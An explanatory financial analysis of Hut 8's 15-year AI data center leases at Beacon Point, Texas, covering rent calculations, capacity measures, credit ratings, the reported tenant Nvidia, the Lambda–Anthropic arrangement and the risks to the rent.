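# Hut 8's $9.8 billion AI data center lease at Beacon Point, Texas

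## What was signed, and the terms needed to read it

The Beacon Point lease is a 15-year agreement for an AI data center, a building full of specialized chips on which companies train AI models and run them for users. The site is in Nueces County, on the Texas coast near Corpus Christi. The landlord is Hut 8 Corp., which grew out of bitcoin mining. Hut 8 has not named the tenant. Hut 8 (2026) announced the lease on May 6, 2026, and put the 15-year rent at $9.8 billion for 352 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity in a data center that had not yet been built. The tenant may extend the lease up to three times, by five years each time. Using all three extensions would bring the total rent to about $25.1 billion.

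Hut 8 has its head office in Miami, and its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Toronto. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes it as a cryptocurrency miner shifting to AI data centers. In the spring of 2026, most of that shift still lay ahead. First-quarter revenue was $71.0 million. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* column reported that $66.0 million of this came from computing, a segment that combines cloud services with bitcoin mining, which is done mostly through an affiliate called American Bitcoin. Digital infrastructure, the segment that includes the data center business, brought in $1.3 million. At that quarter's pace, Hut 8 would need about 35 years to take in $9.8 billion. The company's strength is finding sites with large power connections and then looking for the best-paying use for them. It originally planned Beacon Point for American Bitcoin, and it had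 already signed one AI lease, at a campus called River Bend.

### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

Hut 8 supplies the land, the power connection, the building and the cooling. In June, when it sold bonds to pay for the work, Hut 8 (2026) described the project as a turnkey data center with six data halls, the large rooms that hold the computers, on a property of about 521 acres. The bonds also pay for a substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Jacobs, an engineering company, manages design and construction, and Vertiv, an equipment maker, works on the power and cooling systems. King & Spalding, Hut 8's law firm in the negotiations with Jacobs, describes the construction agreement for the first half of the campus as a multi-billion-dollar contract.

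Hut 8 has said that its tenant will install the computing equipment (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*, Reuters), which includes the chips and servers. The arrangement resembles a restaurant lease in which the landlord provides gas, water and ventilation and the restaurateur buys the ovens.

Hut 8 will deliver a building ready for computers, but not the computers themselves. Some descriptions of the deal make this unclear. Bloomberg Law wrote that Hut 8 would "provide computing power", and Hut 8 itself promises to deliver a 352 MW "AI factory", the chipmaker Nvidia's term for a large AI data center. The distinction affects who bears which risk. If the chips are out of date in four years, the tenant has to decide whether to replace them. Hut 8 lists cost overruns and construction delays among the risks it faces.

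### IT capacity and utility capacity

Data center companies count megawatts in two ways, and press releases often switch between them. IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment. Utility capacity is the power the grid connection can deliver to the whole site, including what the cooling system uses and what the transformers and cables lose. If a site has a 100 MW connection, and cooling and losses need 30 MW on the hottest day of the year, its utility capacity is 100 MW and its IT capacity is 70 MW.

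The Beacon Point lease covers 352 MW of IT capacity, which needs about 500 MW of utility capacity. Hut 8 calls the site a one-gigawatt campus because it has an agreement for 1,000 MW with AEP Texas, the local grid company. That is enough for two phases, each with 352 MW of IT capacity. Once both are leased, the campus is full at 704 MW of IT capacity. The remaining 296 MW is not spare, because supporting that IT capacity takes about 1,000 MW of utility capacity.

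The ratio of IT capacity to utility capacity depends on the design. Hut 8 first planned 224 MW of IT capacity for Phase 1, then redesigned the building for 352 MW on the same land and with the same utility capacity. Because this kind of tenant rents IT capacity, the redesign gave Hut 8 57% more capacity to lease.

Comparing leases requires checking whether a headline's megawatts measure utility capacity or the power available to computers. In December Hut 8 announced another AI lease, worth $7.2 billion, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) gave its size as about 200 MW of utility capacity. At Beacon Point's ratio, that would serve about 140 MW of computers. Dividing $7.2 billion by 200 and $9.8 billion by 352 would therefore compare value per megawatt of utility capacity with value per megawatt of computers.

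### The rent and how long it runs

The Beacon Point lease is triple-net, which means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Suppose a shop rents for $5,000 a month and those three bills come to $1,200. Under an ordinary gross lease, the landlord pays the bills and keeps $3,800. If the lease is triple-net, the shopkeeper pays them, for a total of $6,200, and the landlord keeps the full $5,000. The difference matters more over 15 years, because the tenant pays any increase in taxes or insurance premiums.

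The base term is the period the tenant has committed to, here 15 years. A renewal option allows the tenant to stay longer but does not require it to. At Beacon Point, the tenant has committed to $9.8 billion over the base term. The other $15.3 billion depends on renewal choices it will not have to make until that term nears its end in the early 2040s.

Headlines differ in whether they count renewals. In May, Bloomberg Law led with the committed $9.8 billion. After the tenant took Phase 2 in July, Hut 8 (2026) valued the leases for the whole campus at $19.6 billion over the base term and $50.2 billion with every renewal. Reuters put the $50 billion figure in its headline, though about 60% of it depends on optional renewals.

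Base-term contract value is the sum of all the rent due over the base term, without discounting later payments. A lease at a flat $100 a year for 15 years has a contract value of $1,500, even though $100 due in 15 years is worth only about $42 today at a 6% interest rate. The $9.8 billion also includes a rent escalator, a fixed 3% annual increase in the base rent, so the highest rents come in the later years, when each dollar is worth less in today's terms. The total is a fair measure of what the tenant has promised to pay, but not of what Hut 8 could sell the lease for now.

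### Net operating income

Hut 8 expects the lease to bring in an average of $655 million a year in net operating income (NOI) once the building is complete and the tenant is paying in full. NOI is rent minus the property costs that the tenant does not reimburse, before subtracting interest on debt, depreciation (the yearly charge for a building's wear and aging) and head office costs. For example, a landlord who collects $24,000 a year in rent, spends $1,000 on a gardener and pays $15,000 in mortgage interest has an NOI of $23,000 but is left with $8,000.

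Hut 8 forecasts cumulative NOI of $9.8 billion over the base term, the same as the total rent, which means it expects the tenant to reimburse practically every cost of the property. A triple-net lease makes that plausible, though Hut 8 warns that it may run into non-reimbursable costs it does not yet know of. Profit is also much lower than NOI, because Beacon Point is financed with billions of dollars of debt, and the interest comes out of the $655 million before shareholders receive any of it.

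### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. The three dominant agencies are S&P, Fitch and Moody's. S&P and Fitch use a scale that starts at AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. Ratings of BBB− and above are investment grade. Ratings of BB+ and below are speculative grade, or junk, and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold little or none of it. Moody's uses different labels for the equivalent grades, such as Baa2 for BBB.

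Beacon Point involves ratings of different parties, and they are easy to confuse:

| Who or what | Rating | Steps below AAA |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant | AA− or higher | 3 at most |
| The Beacon Point bonds | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | 8 |
| The earlier River Bend bonds | BBB− | 9 |

The tenant's line in the table comes from Hut 8's bond announcement, which calls the tenant "high-investment-grade" and defines that as a rating of AA− or higher. Few companies have a rating that high. However, the definition applies as of June 9, 2026, and a rating can fall a long way in 15 years. The bonds are rated at least five steps below the tenant, although the tenant's rent will repay them. Hut 8 says it is still pursuing an investment-grade profile for the company itself.

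### Events from May to December 2026

- **May 6:** Hut 8 announces the Phase 1 lease.
- **June 9:** A Hut 8 subsidiary completes the sale of $4.25 billion in bonds to build Phase 1.
- **July 20:** Hut 8 (2026) announces that the same tenant has leased Phase 2, on substantially the same terms.
- **July 28:** The Financial Times reports that the tenant is Nvidia, which neither confirms nor denies it.
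- **August 10:** Hut 8 responds to the governor of Texas.
- **November 4:** Hut 8 publishes its results for the third quarter.
- **December 1:** Hut 8 (2026) announces an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models, at another site.

Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* that Hut 8 did not name the December site. It cannot be Beacon Point, because the December lease uses a grid connection that is already live. Beacon Point is still waiting for energization, when the grid company switches on the connection and the site can draw power.

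By the end of the third quarter of 2026, Hut 8 had delivered nothing to the tenant at Beacon Point and had booked no revenue from either lease. In its November results, Hut 8 (2026) still wrote of moving its contracted projects "toward delivery". The schedule it gave in the summer puts energization in the first quarter of 2027, the first data hall of Phase 1 in the third quarter of that year, and the first of Phase 2 in the second quarter of 2028. Analysts' forecasts follow the same schedule. Verma and Mohanty (2026) report in *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection*, a September S&P Global note, that analysts expected digital infrastructure revenue for the whole company of $5 million in 2026, $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028.

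### What a reader has to find out

The deal is thus a promise of rent for a building that Hut 8 still has to finish. Whether it is a good one depends on the answers to these questions:

1. How much rent does the tenant owe in any given year, and when do the payments start?
2. Who is the tenant, and could it leave before the 15 years are up?
3. Is the rent enough to repay the $4.25 billion in bonds, and who loses money if it is not?
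4. Will the Texas grid deliver 1,000 MW, and on time?
5. Can Hut 8 and its contractors build data halls of this density to the schedule they have given?
6. What do the county and the state want from the project on water, taxes and power bills, and what would that cost?
7. Did Hut 8 get better or worse terms than other former bitcoin miners that have signed AI leases?
8. After interest and overheads, how much is left for Hut 8 and its shareholders?

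## Working out the yearly rent from the $9.8 billion total

Hut 8 announced a $9.8 billion total for the base term and a yearly average. The tenant's first-year rent will differ from that average, but it can be calculated from the total and the rent escalator.

With a flat rent, the tenant would owe $9.8 billion divided by 15, or $653 million, every year. Because the base rent rises 3% a year, the early payments must be smaller and the later ones larger to reach the same total. Call the first year's rent R. The second year's rent is R × 1.03, the third year's is R × 1.03², and so on up to R × 1.03^14 in year 15. The fifteen payments add up to:

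R × (1.03^15 − 1) / 0.03 = R × 18.6

Dividing $9.8 billion by 18.6 gives a first-year rent of about $527 million. Fourteen increases of 3% bring it to about $797 million in year 15. The average is $653 million, close to the $655 million that Hut 8 gives. Rounding explains the gap, since a total of $9.82 billion would also round to $9.8 billion and averages $655 million a year.

The calculation assumes that the whole total is base rent, the tenant pays for the full building from the first day, and the first increase comes after twelve months. On that basis, the yearly rent first passes $655 million in year nine. Rent totals $2.8 billion over the first five years and $3.8 billion over the last five. Using the average to judge whether Hut 8 can pay its bills in 2029 would overstate the cash coming in by more than $100 million a year.

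### Rent per kilowatt

Landlords of large data centers usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, so that buildings of different sizes can be compared. The Phase 1 lease covers 352,000 kilowatts, so a first-year rent of $527 million comes to about $125 per kilowatt per month. The average over the base term is about $155.

The rent does not include electricity. In Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held the day the company announced the lease, chief executive Asher Genoot said its AI leases leave it with no exposure to short-term swings in power prices. He also described the leases as take-or-pay, which means the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity.

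Genoot said that redesigning Phase 1 raised the base-term contract value from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. The same arithmetic on the original 224 MW gives a first-year rent of about $124 per kilowatt per month, nearly the same as for the redesigned building, so the tenant agreed to rent more kilowatts without paying a premium for the denser design. Not all of the additional $3.6 billion in rent is profit, because Hut 8 also has to pay for the equipment that serves the extra 128 MW.

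Genoot told analysts that Hut 8 could probably get another $5 to $10 per kilowatt per month on some deals but chooses not to push for it. On 352 MW, that would add $21 million to $42 million in the first year and, with the escalator, roughly $400 million to $800 million over the base term. He said customers care more about delivery than rent, because a late building leaves them with tens of billions of dollars' worth of idle chips, and that fair prices bring a landlord repeat business. The tenant came back for Phase 2 eleven weeks later. But outsiders can't check how much it would have paid, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to describe his prices as generous.

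### The $25.1 billion with renewals

Hut 8 says that three five-year renewals would raise the contract value to about $25.1 billion. Its May announcement gives the number and length of the renewals but not the way the parties will set the rent. The total offers a clue. If the 3% increases simply carry on after year 15, each year of the second fifteen costs 1.03^15 times, or 1.558 times, the matching year of the first fifteen. The thirty-year total is then:

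$9.8 billion × (1 + 1.558) = $25.1 billion

If the rent stopped rising after year 15, the thirty-year total would be $21.8 billion. If it instead returned to the first-year level and started rising again, the total would be $19.6 billion. Of the three scenarios, only an unbroken 3% annual increase produces Hut 8's number.

The same calculation works for Hut 8's December lease with a frontier AI developer. Faisal reports that the lease has a 3% escalator and gives the tenant two ten-year renewal options, which would raise its value from $7.2 billion to about $21.3 billion. Continuing the 3% increases from year 18 to year 38 also gives $21.3 billion, so Hut 8 seems to calculate its renewal totals the same way each time.

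That is an inference about how Hut 8 arrived at the headline figure, and it does not establish what the lease requires. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* goes further and says the extensions come at pre-agreed terms, with the renewal pricing locked. This fits the arithmetic, but so would a lease that resets the rent to the market level in year 16, if Hut 8 had used 3% growth as its forecast of the market. The lease's renewal clause would show whether the rent is fixed or resets to the market level, and whether any reset has a minimum.

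The difference matters because the tenant alone decides whether to renew. Suppose the renewal rent is fixed on the 3% path, so that year 16 costs about $194 per kilowatt per month, and suppose that today's market rent for a comparable building is the same $125 that the tenant pays in year one:

- If market rents grow 2% a year, a comparable building costs about $168 when the first option comes up. By renewing, the tenant would pay some $110 million a year too much. It would leave, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower rent.
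- If market rents grow 4% a year, a comparable building costs about $225. The tenant would save nearly $130 million a year by staying, and Hut 8 would have to accept the lower rent.

With a fixed renewal price, Hut 8 either keeps the tenant at a below-market rent or has to find a new one in a weak market. Resetting the rent to market rates would give Hut 8 more when rents are high, but the $25.1 billion would then be only a forecast.

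The tenant has reasons to renew even at a rent somewhat above the market. Moving thousands of racks of computers means downtime, and a site with 1,000 MW of utility capacity may still be hard to replace in the 2040s. But the building's age counts against paying that much. Chip designs changed enough that Hut 8 had to redesign Phase 1 before it had built the first data hall. A tenant choosing in about 2042 will be looking at a building laid out for the chips of the late 2020s, and may want a large refit or a discount.

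Lenders to such projects tend to disregard possible lease renewals. When KBRA, a credit rating agency, rated $14 billion of notes for another data center project, it listed as a strength that repayment did not depend on renewal. A cautious reader can likewise judge the Beacon Point deal on the base term alone.

### What the base-term rent is worth when the lease starts

An investor converts the undiscounted $9.8 billion into a value at the start of the lease by discounting each payment. A payment's discounted value is the amount that, invested at a chosen interest rate when the lease starts, would grow to equal the payment by the day it arrives. For a payment in year n and a rate r, that value is the payment divided by (1 + r)^n.

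The table applies this to the Phase 1 rent at two rates. The lower rate, 6.129%, is the interest rate on the bonds that finance Phase 1. The higher rate, 8%, illustrates what an investor might ask for taking more risk.

| Year of the lease | Rent ($ million) | Per kilowatt per month | Value at 6.129% ($ million) | Value at 8% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 527 | $125 | 496 | 488 |
| 5 | 593 | $140 | 440 | 404 |
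| 10 | 687 | $163 | 379 | 318 |
| 15 | 797 | $189 | 327 | 251 |
| All 15 years | 9,800 | $155 on average | 6,090 | 5,360 |

The base-term rent is worth about $6.1 billion discounted at 6.129% and about $5.4 billion at 8%. Both figures are far below $9.8 billion because the average payment arrives more than eight years into the lease and the escalator makes the last payments the largest. The year 15 payment, $797 million, is the largest in the table but has the smallest discounted value at either rate.

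The right discount rate depends on the investor. Bondholders accepted 6.129% for a claim that comes ahead of Hut 8's shareholders, so the shareholders should probably use a higher rate, at least until the building is finished and the tenant is paying. There is also a case for a lower rate, because once the building is complete, the rent is close to an ordinary debt of a company rated AA− or higher, and such companies borrow at low rates. At 5%, the base-term rent would be worth $6.6 billion, and no plausible rate would bring it close to $9.8 billion.

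The table assumes one payment at the end of each year. Rent paid evenly through the year would be worth 3% to 4% more, or about $6.3 billion at the lower rate and $5.6 billion at the higher one. Each year between the valuation date and the start of the lease reduces the value by about a further 6% at the lower rate.

Discounting reduces the value of the renewals even more. If the tenant were certain to renew all three times, with rent rising 3% a year, the $15.3 billion of rent from years 16 to 30 would be worth about $3.9 billion at the start of the lease when discounted at 6.129% a year, and $2.6 billion at 8%. The renewals are worth less than that because the tenant may leave.

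### How phased delivery changes the figures

Hut 8 has given a delivery date for only the first of Phase 1's six data halls. If the tenant starts paying for each hall when Hut 8 hands it over, the first twelve months will bring in less than $527 million. For example, if the six halls were the same size and delivered two months apart, the tenant would pay twelve months of rent on the first hall that year, ten on the second, and so on down to two on the last. That adds up to 42 of a possible 72 months of rent, or about $307 million.

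Whether Hut 8 eventually collects the missing $220 million depends on when the base term begins. If each hall has its own fifteen-year term, Hut 8 collects all the rent, but later. The total stays at $9.8 billion, and its present value at a 6.129% discount rate falls from $6.1 billion to about $5.9 billion. If the fifteen years begin for the whole building when the first hall's term begins, Hut 8 loses the rent for the unpaid months unless the parties set a higher rent to make up for it.

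Based on Hut 8's figures, the tenant appears to pay full rent for all fifteen years. Hut 8 describes the $655 million as the average "upon stabilization", when the tenant is paying in full, and fifteen times $655 million is about $9.8 billion. A start-up period at reduced rent would make the total lower. But the figures may match only because Hut 8 simplified the calculation for a press release.

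The date rent starts may not depend only on delivery. Some leases set a calendar date for rent to begin, which protects the landlord if the tenant is slow to move in. KBRA listed such a clause among the terms that favor the landlord in the data center leases it reviewed. Hut 8's announcement gives a target date for delivering Beacon Point but no date for the first rent payment, so forecasts of its 2027 income depend on assumptions about both dates.

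### What net operating income leaves out

Hut 8 reports $9.8 billion as both the base-term contract value and the cumulative net operating income (NOI). An analyst on the May call asked whether this meant a 100% margin. Genoot answered that the landlord pays only to maintain the building's structure and the landscaping, and that more than 99.9% of the rent becomes NOI.

Taken literally, that puts Hut 8's share of the property costs below about $655,000 a year for a building that will cost billions of dollars. This may well be right in an ordinary year, because a new building needs little work. One serious roof or foundation repair could cost many times as much, but even a $20 million repair would reduce the base-term total by only 0.2%, so NOI would still be practically equal to rent.

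The larger problem is what NOI does not measure. Several large costs fall outside it:

- **Interest and repayment of debt.** A full year's interest on the $4.25 billion of bonds, before any repayment, is about $260 million, or half of the first-year rent.
- **Depreciation.** Genoot put construction costs at $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, which implies $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion for Phase 1. Spread evenly over twenty years, a lifetime chosen here only to show the scale, the charge would be $160 million to $190 million a year.
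- **Head-office costs.** Genoot said these are rising, mostly because Hut 8 is hiring. He regards much of this as spending on future projects and says that the company would need far fewer people just to look after its first two AI leases.
- **Income tax**, on whatever profit remains.

Genoot's point about head-office costs is fair for the lease itself, because a buyer of Beacon Point alone would not need Hut 8's development team. But Hut 8's shareholders pay for the whole team, whether or not it finds another site.

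Hut 8 acknowledges most of these limits. It warns that NOI excludes overheads and depreciation, and that other companies, including real estate investment trusts (companies that own rental property and pass most of their income to shareholders), may calculate it differently. It does not reconcile expected NOI with operating income, the nearest measure under US accounting rules, saying it cannot estimate some of the amounts without unreasonable effort, so investors who want a profit forecast for Beacon Point have to make their own.

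If Hut 8 books Beacon Point as an ordinary operating lease, US accounting rules require it to spread the fixed rent evenly over the term. Its income statement would show about $655 million of rent in the first full year, but it would have received only about $527 million in cash. The gap of nearly $130 million would narrow each year and reverse in the second half of the lease. Early on, the cash flow statement will be the better guide to what the tenant has paid.

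### The second lease

In May the tenant leased only half the campus. Genoot told analysts that the tenant also had a right of first offer on the remaining capacity, which requires a landlord to offer space to the holder before marketing it to others, and a short period of exclusivity in which to decide. The tenant used that right, and Hut 8 announced the Phase 2 lease on July 20.

The financial terms are the same as those of Phase 1, including the escalator and the three renewal options. Hut 8 describes them as "substantially the same terms", so they may differ outside the headline figures.

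| | Each lease | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| Base-term contract value | $9.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Average yearly NOI, once fully paying | $655 million | $1.31 billion |
| Contract value with all renewals | $25.1 billion | $50.2 billion |
| First-year rent (calculated) | $527 million | $1.05 billion |

The first-year figure for the campus combines rent from two different 12-month periods, because Hut 8 expects to deliver the first hall of Phase 2 about nine months after the first hall of Phase 1. If the escalator in each lease runs from that lease's start, the tenant will pay 3% less per kilowatt for Phase 2 than for Phase 1 during about nine months of every year. Hut 8 leased the second half of the campus for the same total as the first, with no increase for the later start. Quartz says the tenant decided to expand because the redesign added capacity. The unchanged price per kilowatt,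 at a site where Hut 8 had already secured a power connection, may have mattered just as much to the tenant.

Discounted to the start of Phase 1, the base-term rent from both leases is worth about $11.9 billion at 6.129% and $10.4 billion at 8%, compared with the headline $19.6 billion. The tenant would have to renew each lease three times for the total to reach $50.2 billion. Hut 8 describes the renewal options as belonging to each lease, so the tenant could apparently keep one building in the 2040s and give up the other.

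## Checking who owes the rent and whether they can leave

Hut 8 (2026) has disclosed little about the company that owes it $19.6 billion under the two leases, except that the company was rated AA− or higher in June. The Tech Capital took the secrecy as a hint that the tenant was a company like Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

On July 28, the Financial Times instead named Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, as the tenant, citing five people familiar with the arrangement. Hut 8 did not respond to requests for comment and Nvidia did not confirm the report, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*. The Next Web suspects a confidentiality clause, because a landlord would normally want to advertise such a tenant.

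### The evidence that the tenant is Nvidia

On August 31, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would lease the data center from Hut 8 and that a cloud company called Lambda would pay Nvidia for access to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* reports that Lambda will sell computing to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, for $35 billion over six years. A source confirmed the Anthropic deal to the news agency AFP. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) also cites a source for the deal and places the project at Hut 8's site in Nueces County. The evidence for Nvidia's role as leaseholder is still the reporting of the two newspapers.

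Nvidia's accounts fit that reporting closely. In Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to July 26, 2026, the company lists $20 billion of data center leases that have not started and that it signed for third parties to use. It names neither the sites nor the landlords, but the leases look very much like the two at Beacon Point:

| | Nvidia's leases for third parties | The Beacon Point leases |
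|---|---|---|
| Total rent | $20 billion, rounded | $19.6 billion |
| Length | About 15 years | 15 years |
| Start | Between early 2027 and January 2029 | First halls due in the third quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028 |
| Rent due by January 2031 | About $3 billion | About $3 billion (calculated) |

The last figure for Beacon Point assumes that Hut 8 delivers the six halls of each phase two months apart.

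If Nvidia is the tenant, its July accounts must include the Beacon Point rent somewhere, and this entry has the right size, length and timing. Nvidia also seems to have signed most of these leases during 2026. Its annual report for the year to January, which edgar.tools reproduces, lists $22.7 billion of leases yet to start, primarily for its own research and development. By July, leases mainly for its own use came to $25 billion, in addition to the $20 billion for third parties.

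The November figures are less helpful because they are too broad to show what happened to one pair of leases. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. As of early December 2026, the identification is unofficial but very probably right.

### The clauses that keep the tenant paying

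The take-or-pay terms that Genoot described in May protect Hut 8 only while the lease is in force. A landlord also needs a ban on termination for convenience, which means ending a lease early when the other side has done nothing wrong. According to secondary reports, the Beacon Point lease has such a ban. Hut 8 mentioned neither protection in its June bond announcement.

The financing is better evidence than the press reports. Investors lent $4.25 billion against a building whose rent has to repay them in full by 2042. They are unlikely to have done so if the tenant could leave in 2030 because it no longer needed the space. The financing doesn't show whether the tenant could terminate for cause, such as repeated power failures or a building delivered far too late.

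Hut 8 has published delivery dates but hasn't said what the tenant may do if Hut 8 misses them. Data center leases often give the tenant rent credits after a grace period, and sometimes a right to cancel after a final deadline. A delay to all of Phase 1 would postpone about $44 million of rent a month. Cancellation would be far worse, because Hut 8 would have spent much of the borrowed money and would need a new tenant for a half-finished building.

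A parent company's guarantee matters when the tenant is a subsidiary with few assets of its own. In June, Hut 8 described the tenant itself as the company with the AA− rating, which suggests that the tenant is not such a subsidiary. If a subsidiary did sign, the rating gives Hut 8 little protection without a written guarantee from the parent, and the bond announcement doesn't mention one.

### Why a chip maker would rent a data center

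Nvidia can sell chips only to customers who have somewhere to run them. In its July accounts, it describes securing land, power and a building shell as a critical phase of building AI infrastructure, and says it helps selected customers do this. *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, explains that Nvidia uses its money to widen access to computing sites, which should raise demand for its technology.

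The rent is small compared with the sales it makes possible. Phase 1 costs the tenant about $527 million in its first year, while Genoot refers to tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in such a building. A lease may also keep competitors out. At a campus in Ohio, Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for an affiliate of OpenAI in return for almost exclusive use of its AI equipment at the site. Google has a similar motive for supporting data centers that use its own chips. The Next Web reports that Google now guarantees $44 billion of lease payments, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier.

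Nvidia carries more of the risk at Beacon Point than in Ohio because it is the tenant and owes the whole rent from the start. In Ohio it is a guarantor, so it pays only if the customer defaults, and its guarantees cover only defined portions of the rent and power bills.

### Who will use the computers

The reported arrangement has four companies in a row:

| Company | What it does | Whom it pays | For how long |
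|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 | Builds and owns the data center | Bondholders | Until 2042 |
| Nvidia | Holds the lease | Hut 8 | 15 years |
| Lambda | Installs the chips and runs the cloud service | Nvidia, an undisclosed amount | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Uses the computing | Lambda, $35 billion | Six years |

Reports differ on how much of the campus this covers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gives roughly 350 MW, which would be one phase. The Korean news report *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026) gives 700 MW, which would be both phases.

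The price suggests that the Lambda deal covers only one of the two phases. Anthropic recently agreed to pay another cloud company, Nscale, $45 billion over six years for a 460 MW site, or about $98 million per megawatt. The Lambda deal works out to $99 million per megawatt if it covers one 352 MW phase, but only $50 million if it covers all 704 MW, which would be an unusually large discount for similar computing. If the deal does cover one phase, the user of the other is not yet publicly known.

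Anthropic would then pay Lambda about $5.8 billion a year, eleven times the first-year rent on Phase 1, though Lambda also has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. The weak point is that Anthropic's six-year contract is shorter than the lease. If both start together, about $3.4 billion of the Phase 1 rent falls due during the contract and $6.4 billion afterwards. Once the contract ends, somebody has to find a new user or pay for an empty building.

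### Whether Nvidia could hand the lease to someone else

Nvidia may not be the company that owes the rent. Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as telling investors in August, "We expect to reassign these leases to third parties." If she was referring to the leases at Beacon Point, Hut 8's security depends on what she meant by "reassign".

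A tenant can transfer its space to another company by subletting it or by assigning the lease. If Nvidia sublets to Lambda, Nvidia remains Hut 8's tenant and owes the rent even if Lambda fails to pay. If Nvidia assigns the lease, Lambda becomes the tenant. The original tenant normally stays liable after an assignment, but the landlord can agree to release it, and some leases set conditions under which the release is automatic.

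Suppose a student rents an apartment with her parents as co-signers and transfers the lease to a friend in the second year. The landlord is as safe as before if her parents remain liable for the rent, but if the new contract releases them, he can collect rent only from the friend.

Lambda would be a much weaker debtor than Nvidia. 金融界 reports that Lambda was negotiating to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, not far above the $9.8 billion in rent for one phase. Nvidia reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October 25, so the first-year rent for the whole campus equals about a day and a half of its profit.

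Press accounts describe an arrangement closer to a sublease, in which Nvidia keeps the lease and Lambda pays Nvidia. Hut 8's bondholders also had good reason to insist that a tenant rated AA− or higher could not leave the contract, but Hut 8 did not say in its bond announcement whether they obtained that protection. The assignment clause, which governs whether the tenant can transfer the lease, is now the most important undisclosed term for judging how safe the rent is.

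### The worry about circular money

The Next Web observes that Nvidia has three roles in the deal: it designed the standard Hut 8 is building to, it will supply the chips, and its rent makes it possible to finance the project. Nvidia has also invested in Lambda and Anthropic, so some of the money Anthropic pays for computing may have come from Nvidia. Some of what Lambda receives will go back to Nvidia for chips and rent.

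A normal lease is evidence of demand, since a company that rents 704 MW for its own use presumably needs it. A chip maker that rents the same space also profits from filling it with chips, so it has a reason to sign before it is sure that anyone will want the computing for 15 years. Nvidia books revenue when it sells the chips but pays the rent over many years, so if it overestimates demand, it will still record the sales well before it has paid all the rent.

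The second part of the worry is that a slump in AI computing would cut Nvidia's chip sales, lower the value of its investments and leave it paying for more unused capacity, all in the same year. In July Nvidia had also committed $36 billion to buying capacity from AI cloud companies that use its equipment, a commitment that shrinks as those companies find other customers. It held $42.8 billion of shares that it classed as current assets, and it has the Ohio guarantees.

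Even if Nvidia's reasons for signing were poor, it would still have to pay Hut 8, and it can afford to. In July it had about $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities against $33 billion of borrowing. In June, the month of the Beacon Point bond sale, it borrowed for ten years at 4.95%. The data center also has an end user, Anthropic, though Anthropic's own ability to pay depends on continued sales growth or new money from investors.

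### What happens if demand for AI computing falls

In a mild downturn, Anthropic might let its contract lapse after six years, and Lambda might not find a replacement at a good price. Nvidia would then owe about $629 million for Phase 1 in the seventh year, with little or no income to offset it. That would be a minor loss for Nvidia, and Hut 8 would still receive its rent. The reply to the circularity worry therefore holds in this case, provided that Nvidia is still liable.

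If demand collapsed and Nvidia's profit fell by 90%, it would still earn about $26 billion a year, and the first-year rent for the whole campus would take up 4% of that. Its supply and capacity commitments would be a heavier burden. Nvidia's July accounts show $267 billion of these falling due by January 2029, mostly for memory and manufacturing. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, but if it had unsold stock and bills of that size, it might well try to renegotiate its leases too. Nvidia seems unlikely today to get into enough trouble to stop paying rent altogether, but the chip industry could change a lot over the 15-year lease.

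If Hut 8 had released Nvidia, the same collapse in demand would leave it with Lambda, a cloud company whose whole business depends on that demand. Under US law, a bankrupt tenant can reject its lease, and the landlord can then claim no more than three years of future rent. Hut 8 would have to find a new tenant while other owners of AI data centers were also looking for tenants.

The circularity argument therefore gives little reason to expect Nvidia to default, but much more reason to worry about what the building will be worth without Nvidia. A lease signed by a chip seller is poor evidence of what computing space will rent for in the 2030s, and Hut 8 will depend on those market rents if Nvidia defaults or leaves at the end of the base term.

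### One company for the whole campus

One tenant leases all 704 MW at Beacon Point, which in July made up 74% of the IT capacity in Hut 8's AI leases. BTW Media warned that a change in this customer's finances, schedule or technical requirements would affect both phases. A dispute over cooling specifications, for example, could delay more than $1 billion a year in rent.

The December lease with another tenant makes Hut 8 less reliant on Beacon Point. secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026) puts Hut 8's new total base-term contract value at $35.4 billion, which lowers Beacon Point's share to 55%. Beacon Point accounts for about 60% of expected yearly NOI.

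Hut 8's leases look riskier when grouped by which company uses the computers. The Tech Capital names Anthropic as the customer at River Bend, Hut 8's other large AI campus, where Google backs the lease payments. If Anthropic also uses one phase of Beacon Point, it would be the user of 597 of the 949 MW that Hut 8 had leased by July. The contracts are with different companies, but a bad year for Anthropic would put pressure on several of them at once.

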